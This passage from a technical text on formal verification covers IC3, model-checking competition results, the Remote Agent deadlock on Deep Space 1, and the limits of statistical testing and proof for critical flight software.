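IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds invariants automatically. The hand proof for the repaired power line used an invariant of this kind, that at most one task is ever outside the idle state. IC3 uses a SAT solver, but it checks one step at a time instead of writing out a whole run.

In the power line example, IC3 can start from state 9, the overload, and work backwards. State 7 leads to state 9, so the spacecraft must never reach state 7. Only state 4, with both tasks cleared, leads to state 7. In the repaired design nothing leads to state 4, because a task may leave idle only while the other is idle. IC3 then tries to remove details from the description of state 4, using the solver to confirm each time that the broader description is still unreachable. It can remove the distinction between "cleared" and "on", which leaves "both tasks are away from idle".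 Ruling this out eliminates states 4, 7, 8 and 9 together. The system starts with both tasks idle, and no step leads from the remaining states to these four, so IC3 has found the invariant used in the hand proof.

For larger designs, IC3 keeps a set of such rules for the states reachable within one step, another for two steps, and so on. When two successive sets are identical, the rules hold after any number of steps and form a proof. If the backward search reaches a starting state instead, it has found a counterexample. IC3 runs out of time or memory when any proof that the design is correct needs a vast number of rules.

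Researchers are still studying how far to generalise each rule. CAV's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 include A-IC3, a version for hardware that uses machine learning to guide this choice. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot make a false invariant pass, because the solver still checks every rule. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, report that their conference added a topic to its call for papers, the use of AI to infer invariants and specifications. The solver cannot provide the same safeguard for specifications, because it cannot check whether an inferred requirement is the one that engineers wanted.

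### What the tools can solve now

Annual competitions give the best picture of current tools. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, gave each tool an hour per task on a 16-core machine with 120 gigabytes of memory. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. Some of the software verifiers use other kinds of program analysis besides model checking.

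| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, safety (bit level) | 330 | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Hardware, liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 (83%) |
| Hardware with memory arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 (53%) |
| C programs, reaching an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) |
| C programs with concurrent tasks | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) |
| C code from real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) |

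The hardware organisers removed tasks that every entrant could solve within ten seconds, so their percentages describe only the harder problems and do not predict results for a typical design. Software adds further difficulties, including pointers, dynamic memory and loops with no fixed limit. Progress on the hard hardware problems is gradual. When the organisers ran a 2020 version of ABC Superprove, a former champion, on the same 330 safety tasks, it solved 255, compared with 274 for rIC3.

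No single algorithm has replaced the others. CPAchecker combines most of the two dozen techniques that Beyer and Strejček list, including bounded model checking, CEGAR and k-induction. A tool with several methods can switch to another when one runs out of time.

A model checker is a complicated program and can be wrong. The software competition deducts 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and 16 for a false alarm, and awards two for a correct proof. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks but declared three faulty programs correct and raised seven false alarms.

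The hardware competition deals with this by requiring evidence. The tool must support a violation with a run that a simulator can replay, and a proof at the bit level with a certificate, such as an invariant, that a separate and much simpler program can check. Preiner and colleagues found that 9 of 992 certificates and 23 of 833 runs at the bit level were incorrect, and did not count those answers. Checking all this evidence took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours to solve the tasks.

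Certificates for software are less developed, particularly for concurrent programs, the kind that runs on autonomous spacecraft. The 2026 competition did not yet require tools to supply a certificate when they declared a concurrent program correct. Deagle, which won that category, declared three faulty programs correct, and iekke, a new tool that placed third, made the same mistake 22 times. Until such certificates are routine, engineers who rely on a "no error found" result for concurrent flight code have good reason to repeat the check with a second, independently built tool.

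## Building a model from flight code, and the Remote Agent deadlock

Before Spin can check existing flight software, someone has to turn the code into a Promela model and decide what to leave out. A bad choice can make the checker miss a real error or report one that the program does not contain. NASA researchers built such models for Remote Agent, the AI system that controlled the agency's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. They modelled part of its code two years before the flight, and another part within days of its deadlock in space.

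### The three parts of Remote Agent

Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed together, accepted goals instead of command sequences. It had only two goals for the flight, according to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000): spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

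The Planner turned these goals into a schedule of activities. To determine the orbit, for example, it scheduled pictures of asteroids and added a turn if the camera was pointing the wrong way. The Executive broke each activity down into commands and monitored the conditions the activity needed, such as the camera staying on. Livingstone compared the commands with sensor readings to diagnose faults and recommend repairs. If no repair worked, the Executive requested a new plan from the Planner.

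The Executive was a Lisp program that ran many tasks at once, so it was the natural place to look for errors that testing might miss.

### From 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they modelled the core of the Executive in April and May 1997. They concentrated on the mechanism that stops tasks from interfering with each other. If one task needs the camera on and another needs it off, the first to lock its condition in a "lock table" gets the setting it needs. A separate database records which conditions actually hold on board. If a locked condition stops holding, perhaps because a switch has failed, a background task called the daemon must find the mismatch and interrupt every task that relies on the condition.

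The researchers kept the operations on the lock table and dropped almost everything else. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela, with only a few tasks and conditions. This took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. The checking took about one week, very little of it computer time. Depending on the version of the model, Spin explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 0.5 to 20 seconds.

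They checked two requirements. The first, that a task releases all its locks before it ends, became an assertion at the end of each task. The second was a formula in linear temporal logic:

```
G (condition_broken → F tasks_informed)
```

It requires that whenever a locked condition breaks, the tasks that depend on it eventually learn of this and stop.

The researchers used Spin's counterexamples to find five errors in the Lisp code. One violated the first requirement and three violated the second. The fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The error with the locks occurred because the programmers had arranged for an interrupted task to release its locks, but had not protected the release itself from interruption. If the condition broke during the release, the task ended with the lock still in place. The Remote Agent programmers told the researchers that testing would probably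 not have found these errors, and that one error revealed a major flaw in the design.

### The missed signal

One of the five errors matters most for what happened later. It was in the daemon, which repeats this loop:

```
1. compare the lock table with the database; repair any mismatch
2. if the event count equals the remembered count:
3.     wait for a signal
   otherwise: remember the new count
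```

Any change to the lock table or the database raises the event count and sends a signal, which restarts the daemon if it is waiting. The count is meant to catch changes that occur while the daemon is busy. Suppose the camera switches off once while a task needs it. This can happen at four places in the loop.

| When the camera switches off | What follows |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Step 1 finds the mismatch. |
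| Between steps 1 and 2 | The count has changed, so the daemon repeats the loop and finds the mismatch. |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | The daemon has already found the count unchanged. The signal has no effect, because the daemon is not yet waiting. The daemon then starts to wait. |
| After step 3 | The signal restarts the daemon, which finds the mismatch. |

The daemon therefore misses any change between steps 2 and 3, and if no other event follows, it waits forever while the task continues without its camera. The faulty power-line design has the same gap between checking and acting.

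Havelund and colleagues suggested putting steps 2 and 3 in a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another task. The camera can then switch off only before step 2 or after step 3, and the daemon handles both cases correctly.

### The deadlock in flight

Ground controllers received confirmation that Remote Agent was in charge at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. Sources disagree about how far away the probe was. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) gives 120 million kilometres in an entry from that evening, and JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, issued the same day, gives nearly the same figure. A NASA project page gives "more than 60,000,000 miles (96,500,000 kilometers)", and *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) gives 96 million kilometres. The higher figure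 is almost certainly right, because Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, also wrote that a radio signal took over 13 minutes to make the round trip. That fits a distance of 120 million kilometres, while a round trip over 96 million would have taken less than 11 minutes.

When the team simulated a camera stuck in the "on" position, the Planner produced a new plan that allowed for it. The probe then photographed asteroids and started its ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the experiment, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine. The Executive was no longer carrying out the plan, although the probe and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, which had achieved about 70 per cent of its objectives.

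By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that carried out plans. Two tasks were supposed to restart each other. Task A waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2, while task B signalled event 1 and then waited for event 2. Both used a count, as the daemon did, to avoid waiting for an event that had already happened. The deadlock needs only four steps:

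1. Task A finds the count for event 1 unchanged, so its next step is to wait.
2. Task B signals event 1. The count rises, but the signal has no effect because task A is not yet waiting.
3. Task B finds the count for event 2 unchanged and waits for event 2.
4. Task A waits for event 1.

Each task is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, which is why the mistake stopped the Executive permanently. The same mistake would have left the daemon waiting only until the next change to the lock table or the database.

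The deadlock had never occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes a developer who put the number of ground runs at about 3,000. The tests left the order of steps to chance. Bernard and colleagues explain that the team also chose them to exercise Remote Agent's descriptions of the spacecraft, and tested the underlying program only as a side effect. They concluded that formal methods suited this program better, particularly its concurrent parts. Because the program stays the same from one mission to the next, several missions can share the cost.

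### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight they also designed a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. They tested both the patch and the experiment in about ten hours. On Wednesday the managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new experiment but refused the patch. They said the patch had not been tested enough, and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

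In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues did not find this surprising. Every correction alters a program that has already passed many tests, and there was no time to repeat them all. On one of the most realistic test facilities, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. Remote Agent's change board had therefore become steadily stricter, rejecting 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep a known bug and plan the flight to avoid it.

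The unpatched software ran on Friday, with a contingency procedure ready in case it deadlocked again. It did not, and the team met its remaining objectives. A different but harmless fault occurred when a message about the ion engine was lost, which left Remote Agent's record of the engine's state wrong for the rest of the run.

### A weekend search for the error

The researchers who carried out the 1997 study wanted to know whether their tools could have found the deadlock before the flight. They obtained the Executive's source code on Friday and gave themselves until Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return. They knew that the failure involved communication between a Planner process and an Executive process, but not where the error was.

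One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon the group passed these to a second group, explaining how the code worked but not what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had built a small model in Java, and the model checker reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

This is good evidence that model checking can expose such an error quickly, but weaker evidence that it could have found this one unaided, because people chose the 700 lines. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The model checker turned a suspicion into a definite sequence of steps. Once the researchers knew which fragment to examine, simplifying it took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks for the earlier model.

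The 1997 study could not have caught the deadlock, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. Its purpose was to evaluate model checking, and the researchers had neither the task nor the resources to cover the whole Executive. The new code repeated an error that Spin had already found elsewhere in the same program.

CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, an interview with Ron Garret, suggests how this happened. Garret designed the special-purpose language his colleagues used to program the Executive. He recalls a proof that programs in this language could not deadlock if they used only its constructs. But a programmer who could not get the behaviour he needed called a lower-level Lisp function, and Garret blames himself for not warning him. The published code fragment fits this account because it reads the event count as `esl::event-count`, and in Lisp the double colon gives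 access to names that a package normally keeps internal.

Garret's memory is unreliable on some points. He puts the probe 150 million miles away, and he remembers the blocked run continuing after the team sent the missing event, whereas reports from the time say the team ended the run. The explanation is still plausible. A proof about a language covers only programs that stay within that language, so someone, or preferably a tool, has to check that they do.

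### How a model can hide an error or invent one

In 1997 the researchers used their judgement to simplify the code and did not prove that the model kept all of the code's errors. They could check each counterexample against the Lisp code, and all five errors they found were real. They had no similar check for errors that the simplification had removed.

A simplified model that over-approximates a program, such as the one in CEGAR, allows every real run and possibly others, so it can produce a spurious counterexample but cannot hide a violation of a safety property. An under-approximation allows only some of the real runs. Its counterexamples are genuine, but if it has none, the missing runs may still violate the property. Here are four ways to simplify a program, using the radio that needs a battery charge of at least 20 per cent and the event counts in Remote Agent.

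| Simplification | Can hide an error | Can invent an error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the charge never falls below 20 per cent | yes | no |
| Leave out the charge, and let the radio either switch on or stay off at any time | no | yes |
| Count events modulo 3 | yes | yes |
| Record only whether two counts are equal | no | yes |

The first two both remove the battery charge from the model. Assuming a good battery excludes every run in which the charge is low. Allowing both outcomes keeps those runs but adds impossible ones in which the radio switches on with an empty battery.

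The event counts in Remote Agent could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. Spin might still find a deadlock, but it could never finish searching a correct version. For the weekend model, the researchers counted modulo 3, so the count ran 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. Suppose a task remembers the count as 1, and three events then occur. The real count is now 4, so the real task continues, but the model's count is 1 again, so the modeled task waits. The model therefore contains a missed signal that the program does not have, and it omits the run in which the task continues, along with any later error in that run. Because the two tasks mostly take turns, neither is likely to get three events ahead, and the deadlock Spin found was real. But the researchers had not proved the simplification safe, so a result of "no deadlock" would have been weaker evidence.

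**Predicate abstraction.** The researchers later built a tool that replaces the counts in a Java program with chosen facts about them, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". For each statement, the tool uses an automatic prover to work out how the facts can change. If the counts were equal before an event, they are unequal afterwards. If they were already unequal, the tool can't tell from this fact alone whether they now match, so the simplified program allows both possibilities. It therefore includes every real run, along with extra runs in which a task waits when it should continue. The engineer can remove these by adding a second fact, whether the task's count is behind the event's, because a task that is behind stays behind when another event occurs. If the engineer chooses poor facts, the model allows so many extra runs that the engineer can't use it to prove anything interesting.

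Deadlock is an exception to the rule that over-approximation does not hide errors. Suppose two tasks are both waiting for the battery to reach 20 per cent, which it never will. In a model that omits the battery charge, either task may continue, so the checker finds no deadlock. The engineer can avoid this by recording exactly where each task is in its code and checking a safety property instead, for example that the two tasks are never both waiting. The checker can then find the error despite the extra steps the model allows, because the model can still reach the state in which both tasks are waiting.

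### Extracting models from Java and C

Because the modelling had taken 12 person-weeks in 1997, the researchers decided to automate the translation. They chose Java because they doubted that NASA had much future use for Lisp. Their tool, Java PathFinder, translated Java programs, including those with several tasks, into Promela so that Spin could search them for deadlocks and broken assertions. By the time of the weekend search, it could handle much of Java. The researchers also used it on a 1,500-line game server and on two NASA communication protocols, one for satellites and one for Space Shuttle ground control. Java PathFinder could not read Remote Agent's Lisp, so the researchers still had to write the Java model of the deadlock by hand.

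In 2000, a new version of Java PathFinder ran the compiled Java program directly instead of translating it into Promela. It saved the state wherever the scheduler could choose between tasks, and later returned to try the other choices. This approach, called program model checking, removes the risk of a faulty translation but makes state explosion worse, because a real program has far more detail than a hand-made model.

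JPL's engineers used a tool called Modex to extract Promela models from code written in C, the usual language of flight software. The engineer lists the functions to include, and Modex by default turns each C statement into one step of the model. The engineer can also set it to simplify particular statements.

NASA's rules prevented the engineers from publishing flight code, so they demonstrated the method on a published algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use at once. The algorithm came with a four-page proof. Some years later, an attempt to repeat the proof with a theorem prover took months and revealed that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Leslie Lamport then showed that a model checker could find the flaw in less than two days, with most of that time spent writing the model. With Modex and Spin, finding the flaw took 12 seconds, including 0.02 seconds for the search.

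To use the tools, the engineers wrote a short test program in which one task adds the numbers 0 to 9 to the queue and another removes them, checking that they arrive in order. Spin found a run in which the first task pauses just before completing its first addition. The second task should find the queue empty, but it removes a 0, then removes the same 0 again. The search covered only this test program, in which both tasks work at the same end of the queue, so finding no error would not have shown that the queue worked for three tasks.

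### Curiosity

JPL used the same tools on the software of the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012. The software runs 120 tasks in parallel, and similar software on earlier missions had often failed because of the order in which tasks ran. Searching all 120 tasks together was out of the question, so the engineers chose a few components where a concurrency error would be especially damaging:

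- the procedure that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control when it starts up
- the file system for its flash memory
- the subsystem that manages its data.

For small, critical algorithms, Modex extracted models directly from the C code. Engineers still had to model larger subsystems by hand. The largest was the data-management subsystem, whose 45,000 lines of C became about 1,600 lines of Promela. The engineers built this model with the subsystem's designer, who could say which details mattered.

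In most cases Spin found subtle concurrency errors, which the engineers could correct before launch. They repeated the file-system check after every change to the code, and it often caught new mistakes. A model checked only once does not cover code written later, which is how Remote Agent's deadlock was missed.

Most of the rover's software never went through a model checker. JPL checked the code as a whole with methods that took less effort. Four analysis programs examined it every night for common faults, and engineers held 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012. The reviews covered about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools, about 84 per cent of which led to changes. Assertions made up more than two per cent of the code and stayed active in flight. If one failed, the spacecraft would normally enter a safe state and wait for help.

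### ICAROUS

In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Humphrey and Muñoz applied Spin to ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for autonomous unmanned aircraft. They already knew that the part of the program that starts the planned flight after takeoff was not behaving as expected. They used Spin to find out why and to try out corrections.

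They modelled the module that makes decisions, the module that guides the aircraft along its route, and the simulator that runs the two. They left out the modules that watch for other aircraft and plan routes around forbidden areas. They wrote the model by hand from the C++ and Python code, but gave each function in the code its own procedure in the model, usually with a similar name, so that others could compare the two.

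Two of Humphrey and Muñoz's simplifications show the trade-off between missing real errors and reporting false ones. Their model leaves out the aircraft's position and has the aircraft reach each waypoint after one, two or three time steps, with Spin trying every combination. These combinations may include flights that no real aircraft could make, but they exclude longer delays, so Spin could miss an error that depends on one. The model also fixes the length of the flight plan at six. They argue that the decision logic does not fundamentally change with the length of the plan, which is reasonable but not a proof.

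The decision module has separate handlers for takeoff, the planned flight and landing. Each handler has a start, a main stage and an end, and a higher-priority handler can interrupt a lower-priority one. Humphrey and Muñoz needed four versions of the model to represent this behavior correctly.

| Version | What went wrong | Requirement that exposed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After takeoff, no handler ever started the planned flight | The mission eventually enters its flight phase | Set the phase to "flight" when takeoff ends |
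| 2 | The flight handler kept restarting and sent the same plan repeatedly | The plan is sent once and never again | Send the plan at the start, then stay in the main stage |
| 3 | When landing interrupted the flight handler, its end stage never ran | The planned flight is eventually engaged, and later disengaged | Run the end stage before landing takes over |
| 4 | Nothing: all three requirements held | | |

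In versions 2 and 3, Humphrey and Muñoz noticed the odd behaviour while reading the output of ordinary simulations. They then wrote a requirement that ruled it out, and Spin's counterexample showed how it arose. After they corrected the design, checking the same requirement confirmed that the behaviour could not occur in any run of the model.

Their model is a single process that calls the modules in a fixed order, as the simulator does. On an aircraft, the ICAROUS modules are separate applications that exchange messages, so their steps can interleave. The model leaves out this interleaving, so a missed signal like the one that stopped Remote Agent cannot occur in it. Checking for one would require modeling each module as its own process.

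## How much to prove, test and simulate

No project proves everything about its software. Even on Curiosity, JPL used a model checker for only a few critical parts. Engineers have to choose among proof, simulation and testing for each requirement. The choice depends on how rare failures must be, what kind of error could cause them, and whether a tool can handle a model that contains the relevant behaviour.

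For the spacecraft with the heater and the radio, a proof suits the rule that the two never run together, because that rule depends on the order of a few steps. Engineers would simulate many eclipses to check whether the battery lasts through one, because that depends on temperatures and currents that vary continuously. They would have to test real relays to find out whether one still opens after a year in the cold, because that depends on the metal.

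### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is `e^(-rn)`, which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. If it were higher, the test would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a failure. The same rule works for separate trials, such as landings, with n as the number of trials.

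| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10⁷ hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 10⁹ hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Remote Agent ran for 300 hours in ground tests without a deadlock, which was enough only for the top row. In space, it deadlocked within about 20 hours.

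The bottom row is the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. It is less extreme than it looks, because 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They also note that, for someone who knows nothing else about a program, testing it for t hours without a failure justifies only even odds that it will run for another t hours without one.

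The formula assumes that test inputs arrive as they would in service. Good testers often pick awkward cases instead, because those expose more errors per hour. Such tests improve the program, but engineers cannot count them in the formula. Similar arithmetic applies to statistical model checking, in which engineers run random simulations of a formal model.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, turned this arithmetic into a general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They concluded that no statistical method could show that such software was reliable enough.

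They accept that a program does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. They assume that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, that testing runs at the same speed as real operation, and that testers see only inputs and outputs. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight must be 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

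Butler and Finelli consider two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the table is a coincidence.) Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing less than quadrupled the mean time to failure. They also cite data from large systems in which roughly a third of the faults each caused an error about once every 5,000 years of running.

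The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together is only about 10⁻⁸ per hour. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

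Testing cannot confirm that the versions in a particular system fail independently, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk of one by a factor of more than 300.

This argument does not show that proof can achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli write that no experiment can establish whether voting or formal verification produces more reliable software at that level. The choice between them has to rest on extrapolation or other reasoning.

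### Replies to the argument

Engineers can now run many emulated copies of a system at once, faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that this allows far more testing. The limit then becomes trust in the test equipment and in the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator omits the condition that causes failures, another billion simulated hours will not remove that doubt.

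Systems that act rarely need fewer test cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes one decision a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per decision, would need 1.3 years of testing for the same target. Testing may not be this short for spacecraft planners, because such systems usually take longer to process each input. If every plan took a minute to compute, testing would take about 790 years.

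Many autonomous systems do not need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an uncrewed probe can tolerate one instrument failure per 10,000 hours, 100 simulators can supply the evidence for that rate in under two weeks, as long as the simulation is realistic.

**Evidence of perfection.** Littlewood and Strigini treat a proof as evidence that a program may contain no relevant fault. A proof does not give a failure rate. Littlewood and John Rushby apply this idea to systems with two channels, a complex one and a simple one that can take over. Suppose tests show that the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and an assessor puts the chance that the simple one has any fault at one in 1,000. If doubts about the two channels are unrelated, the system's chance of failing on a demand is at most one in 10 million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls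 this calculation pure arithmetic. The one-in-1,000 figure is hard to justify because, as Littlewood and Strigini complain, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Standards have not resolved the problem. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

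### Four teams and a Mars rover

Engineers also need to know which method finds the most errors for a given effort, but there is little evidence on this. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz) reviewed 195 studies. Many did not rigorously measure how well their method worked, and there was very little evidence that the methods suited industry.

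In 2004, Brat and colleagues published one of the few controlled comparisons, an experiment on NASA's K9 rover. They translated the core of the program that carries out the rover's plans into 7,300 lines of Java, then put back errors that its developers had corrected earlier. The ten that could occur during the experiment were deadlocks, mistakes in carrying out plans, and one data race, in which two tasks use the same variable at the same time and at least one changes it.

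Each team had two members and 48 working hours, divided equally among three successive versions of the code. One team tested the program, and another used the model checker Java PathFinder. A third used runtime analysis, which examines one run for signs of errors that could occur in other runs. For instance, two tasks might deadlock under different timing if one takes lock A and then lock B while the other takes B and then A. The fourth team applied static analysis, which examines code without running it, to a C version with different errors, so Brat and colleagues left that team's results out of the comparison.

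| Seeded error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | found | found | found |
| Subtle deadlock | missed | found | found |
| Most complex deadlock | missed | missed | found |
| Data race | missed | found in every version | found in the last version |

The runtime tool could detect only deadlocks over locks, so it could not detect the most complex deadlock, in which tasks waited for signals, as in Remote Agent. The testers also missed two errors that malformed plans would have triggered, because they had meant to write such plans but did not work through the combinations systematically. The runtime team did best on errors in carrying out plans, which it often found as the testers did, by comparing printed output with what the plan required.

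The model-checking team spent hours on its first counterexample before finding that it was spurious, because the team had replaced every operation on time values in the model with an arbitrary choice. The team switched to a simplification that allowed fewer behaviours, and accepted that this might hide errors. False alarms became rarer with each version as the team got to know the code, so the initial effort would matter less on a long project.

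The ranking was different for the 18 reported errors that nobody had planted. Model checking found only two, and other teams also found both. Brat and colleagues excluded all 18 because they could not tell whether some were the same fault with different symptoms. Their reason is sound, but the exclusion removed the category in which testing and runtime analysis did best.

The teams were also tiny, their members used the method they knew best, and one member of the model-checking team had helped develop its tool. Brat and colleagues claim no statistical validity. Their results are good evidence that tests miss errors that depend on a rare order of events, as Remote Agent's flight had already suggested, but they are not enough to rank the methods in general.

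### Lockheed Martin's unmanned aircraft

Model checking did better still in a study of flight-control software for a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010, *Software Model Checking Takes Off*). Two teams worked from the same requirements to examine the part of the software that compares redundant inputs and decides which to trust. One team tested it and the other checked it with NuSMV. The aircraft has a copy of this part for each of its ten control surfaces. The part consists almost entirely of yes-or-no values and short lists of modes, so it suited BDDs, even though its largest component had 6 × 10¹³ reachable states.

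The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testers found none. Lockheed Martin rated six of the errors and judged none serious enough to affect flight safety. Of the other six, two led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three arose because the software did not yet implement some requirements. Many of the errors appeared only after intermittent or nearly simultaneous failures, which a tester would rarely produce.

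Two accounts disagree about how much effort testing took. Miller (2012), in *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, attributes 40 per cent of the total effort to model checking and 60 per cent to testing. But the 2010 article he co-wrote says the testers spent almost half as much time as the model-checking team. Testing found no errors, but it is unclear whether it took half as much effort again as model checking or had only about half the time. The error counts are firmer evidence than any claim about effort. Miller and colleagues also concede that the tests were not comprehensive, and their own organisations had developed the translation software that model checking relied on. Even so, both teams concluded that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find design errors.

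Formal verification may take longer on a first project than on later ones. When Rockwell Collins used a theorem prover to verify a microprocessor's built-in instructions, the work took 308 hours per instruction. Its next processor took 38 hours per instruction, partly because the design was simpler and partly because the engineers had experience and models they could reuse. Better translation of a model into the model checker's input language can also save computer time. For one model, it cut a NuSMV check from over 29 hours to less than a second.

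### A file system that defeated the provers

JPL had much less success with proof when it built a file system for its spacecraft. In January 2004, 18 Martian days after landing, the Spirit rover stopped communicating normally. Its file system reserved memory according to the number of files in flash storage, including deleted ones. As files accumulated, it needed more memory than the rover had, and the rover kept restarting. *Putting Flight Software Through the Paces with Testing, Model Checking, and Constraint-Solving*, by Groce, Holzmann and colleagues, describes the replacements JPL then developed. One requirement was that an operation interrupted by a restart must take effect completely or not at all.

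JPL's engineers began with the theorem prover ACL2. Groce, Havelund and colleagues report in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* that three months of work and more than 230 theorems established one result, that the function for creating a directory gives the right answer if it finishes. The proof applied only to the design, not to the C code.

Automatic tools also had limited success. BLAST and MAGIC, which build abstract models from code, could neither prove nor refute the requirements for a 50-line function that tidies up file names. CBMC, a bounded model checker, verified the function for names of up to six characters but ran out of time on longer ones.

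The engineers meant to rely on random testing only until something better was ready. They applied the same random operations to their file system and to a Linux one, injected faults into their own, and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one system was wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct answer beforehand. The test program mostly reused earlier file names, because operations on other names would usually fail. The engineers also made the simulated memory unrealistically small to make rare situations common. They could run a million tests overnight, so they could expect to find a one-in-a-million error within a few nights. They ended up with over 200 failing tests, each reduced to the steps that mattered.

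Later they connected Spin to the real C code. Spin chose an operation, ran the code, saved the state and returned to it to try other operations. There were trillions of states, so even week-long runs did not finish, and finding no error did not prove the code correct. But Spin reached every kind of flash-memory state on the engineers' list of those they knew to be reachable, while three hours of random testing reached at most 65 per cent of them.

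Both methods missed errors in reading and writing files because the engineers had limited the inputs to reasonable sizes. A tool called Splat found them by directed testing, in which a solver works out inputs that send the program down a path it has not yet taken. Splat produced numbers so large that a calculation overflowed, and the check that should have rejected them failed to do so. Once those errors were corrected, Splat found nothing else the other methods had missed.

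Groce and colleagues warn that they did not give each method the same effort, and the tools have improved since. Code of this kind can be proved correct. A group in Australia did it for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. But JPL had a deadline, and its requirements and hardware kept changing. Every change can invalidate a proof, whereas engineers can simply rerun random tests.

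### Errors in verified systems

Software still needs testing after it has been proved correct. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes, as did the published proof of the queue algorithm that JPL checked. A sound proof still applies only to the model. A bridge builder can allow for an imperfect model by making the beams stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no comparable margin, because one unforeseen combination of events can make it fail.

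In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results.

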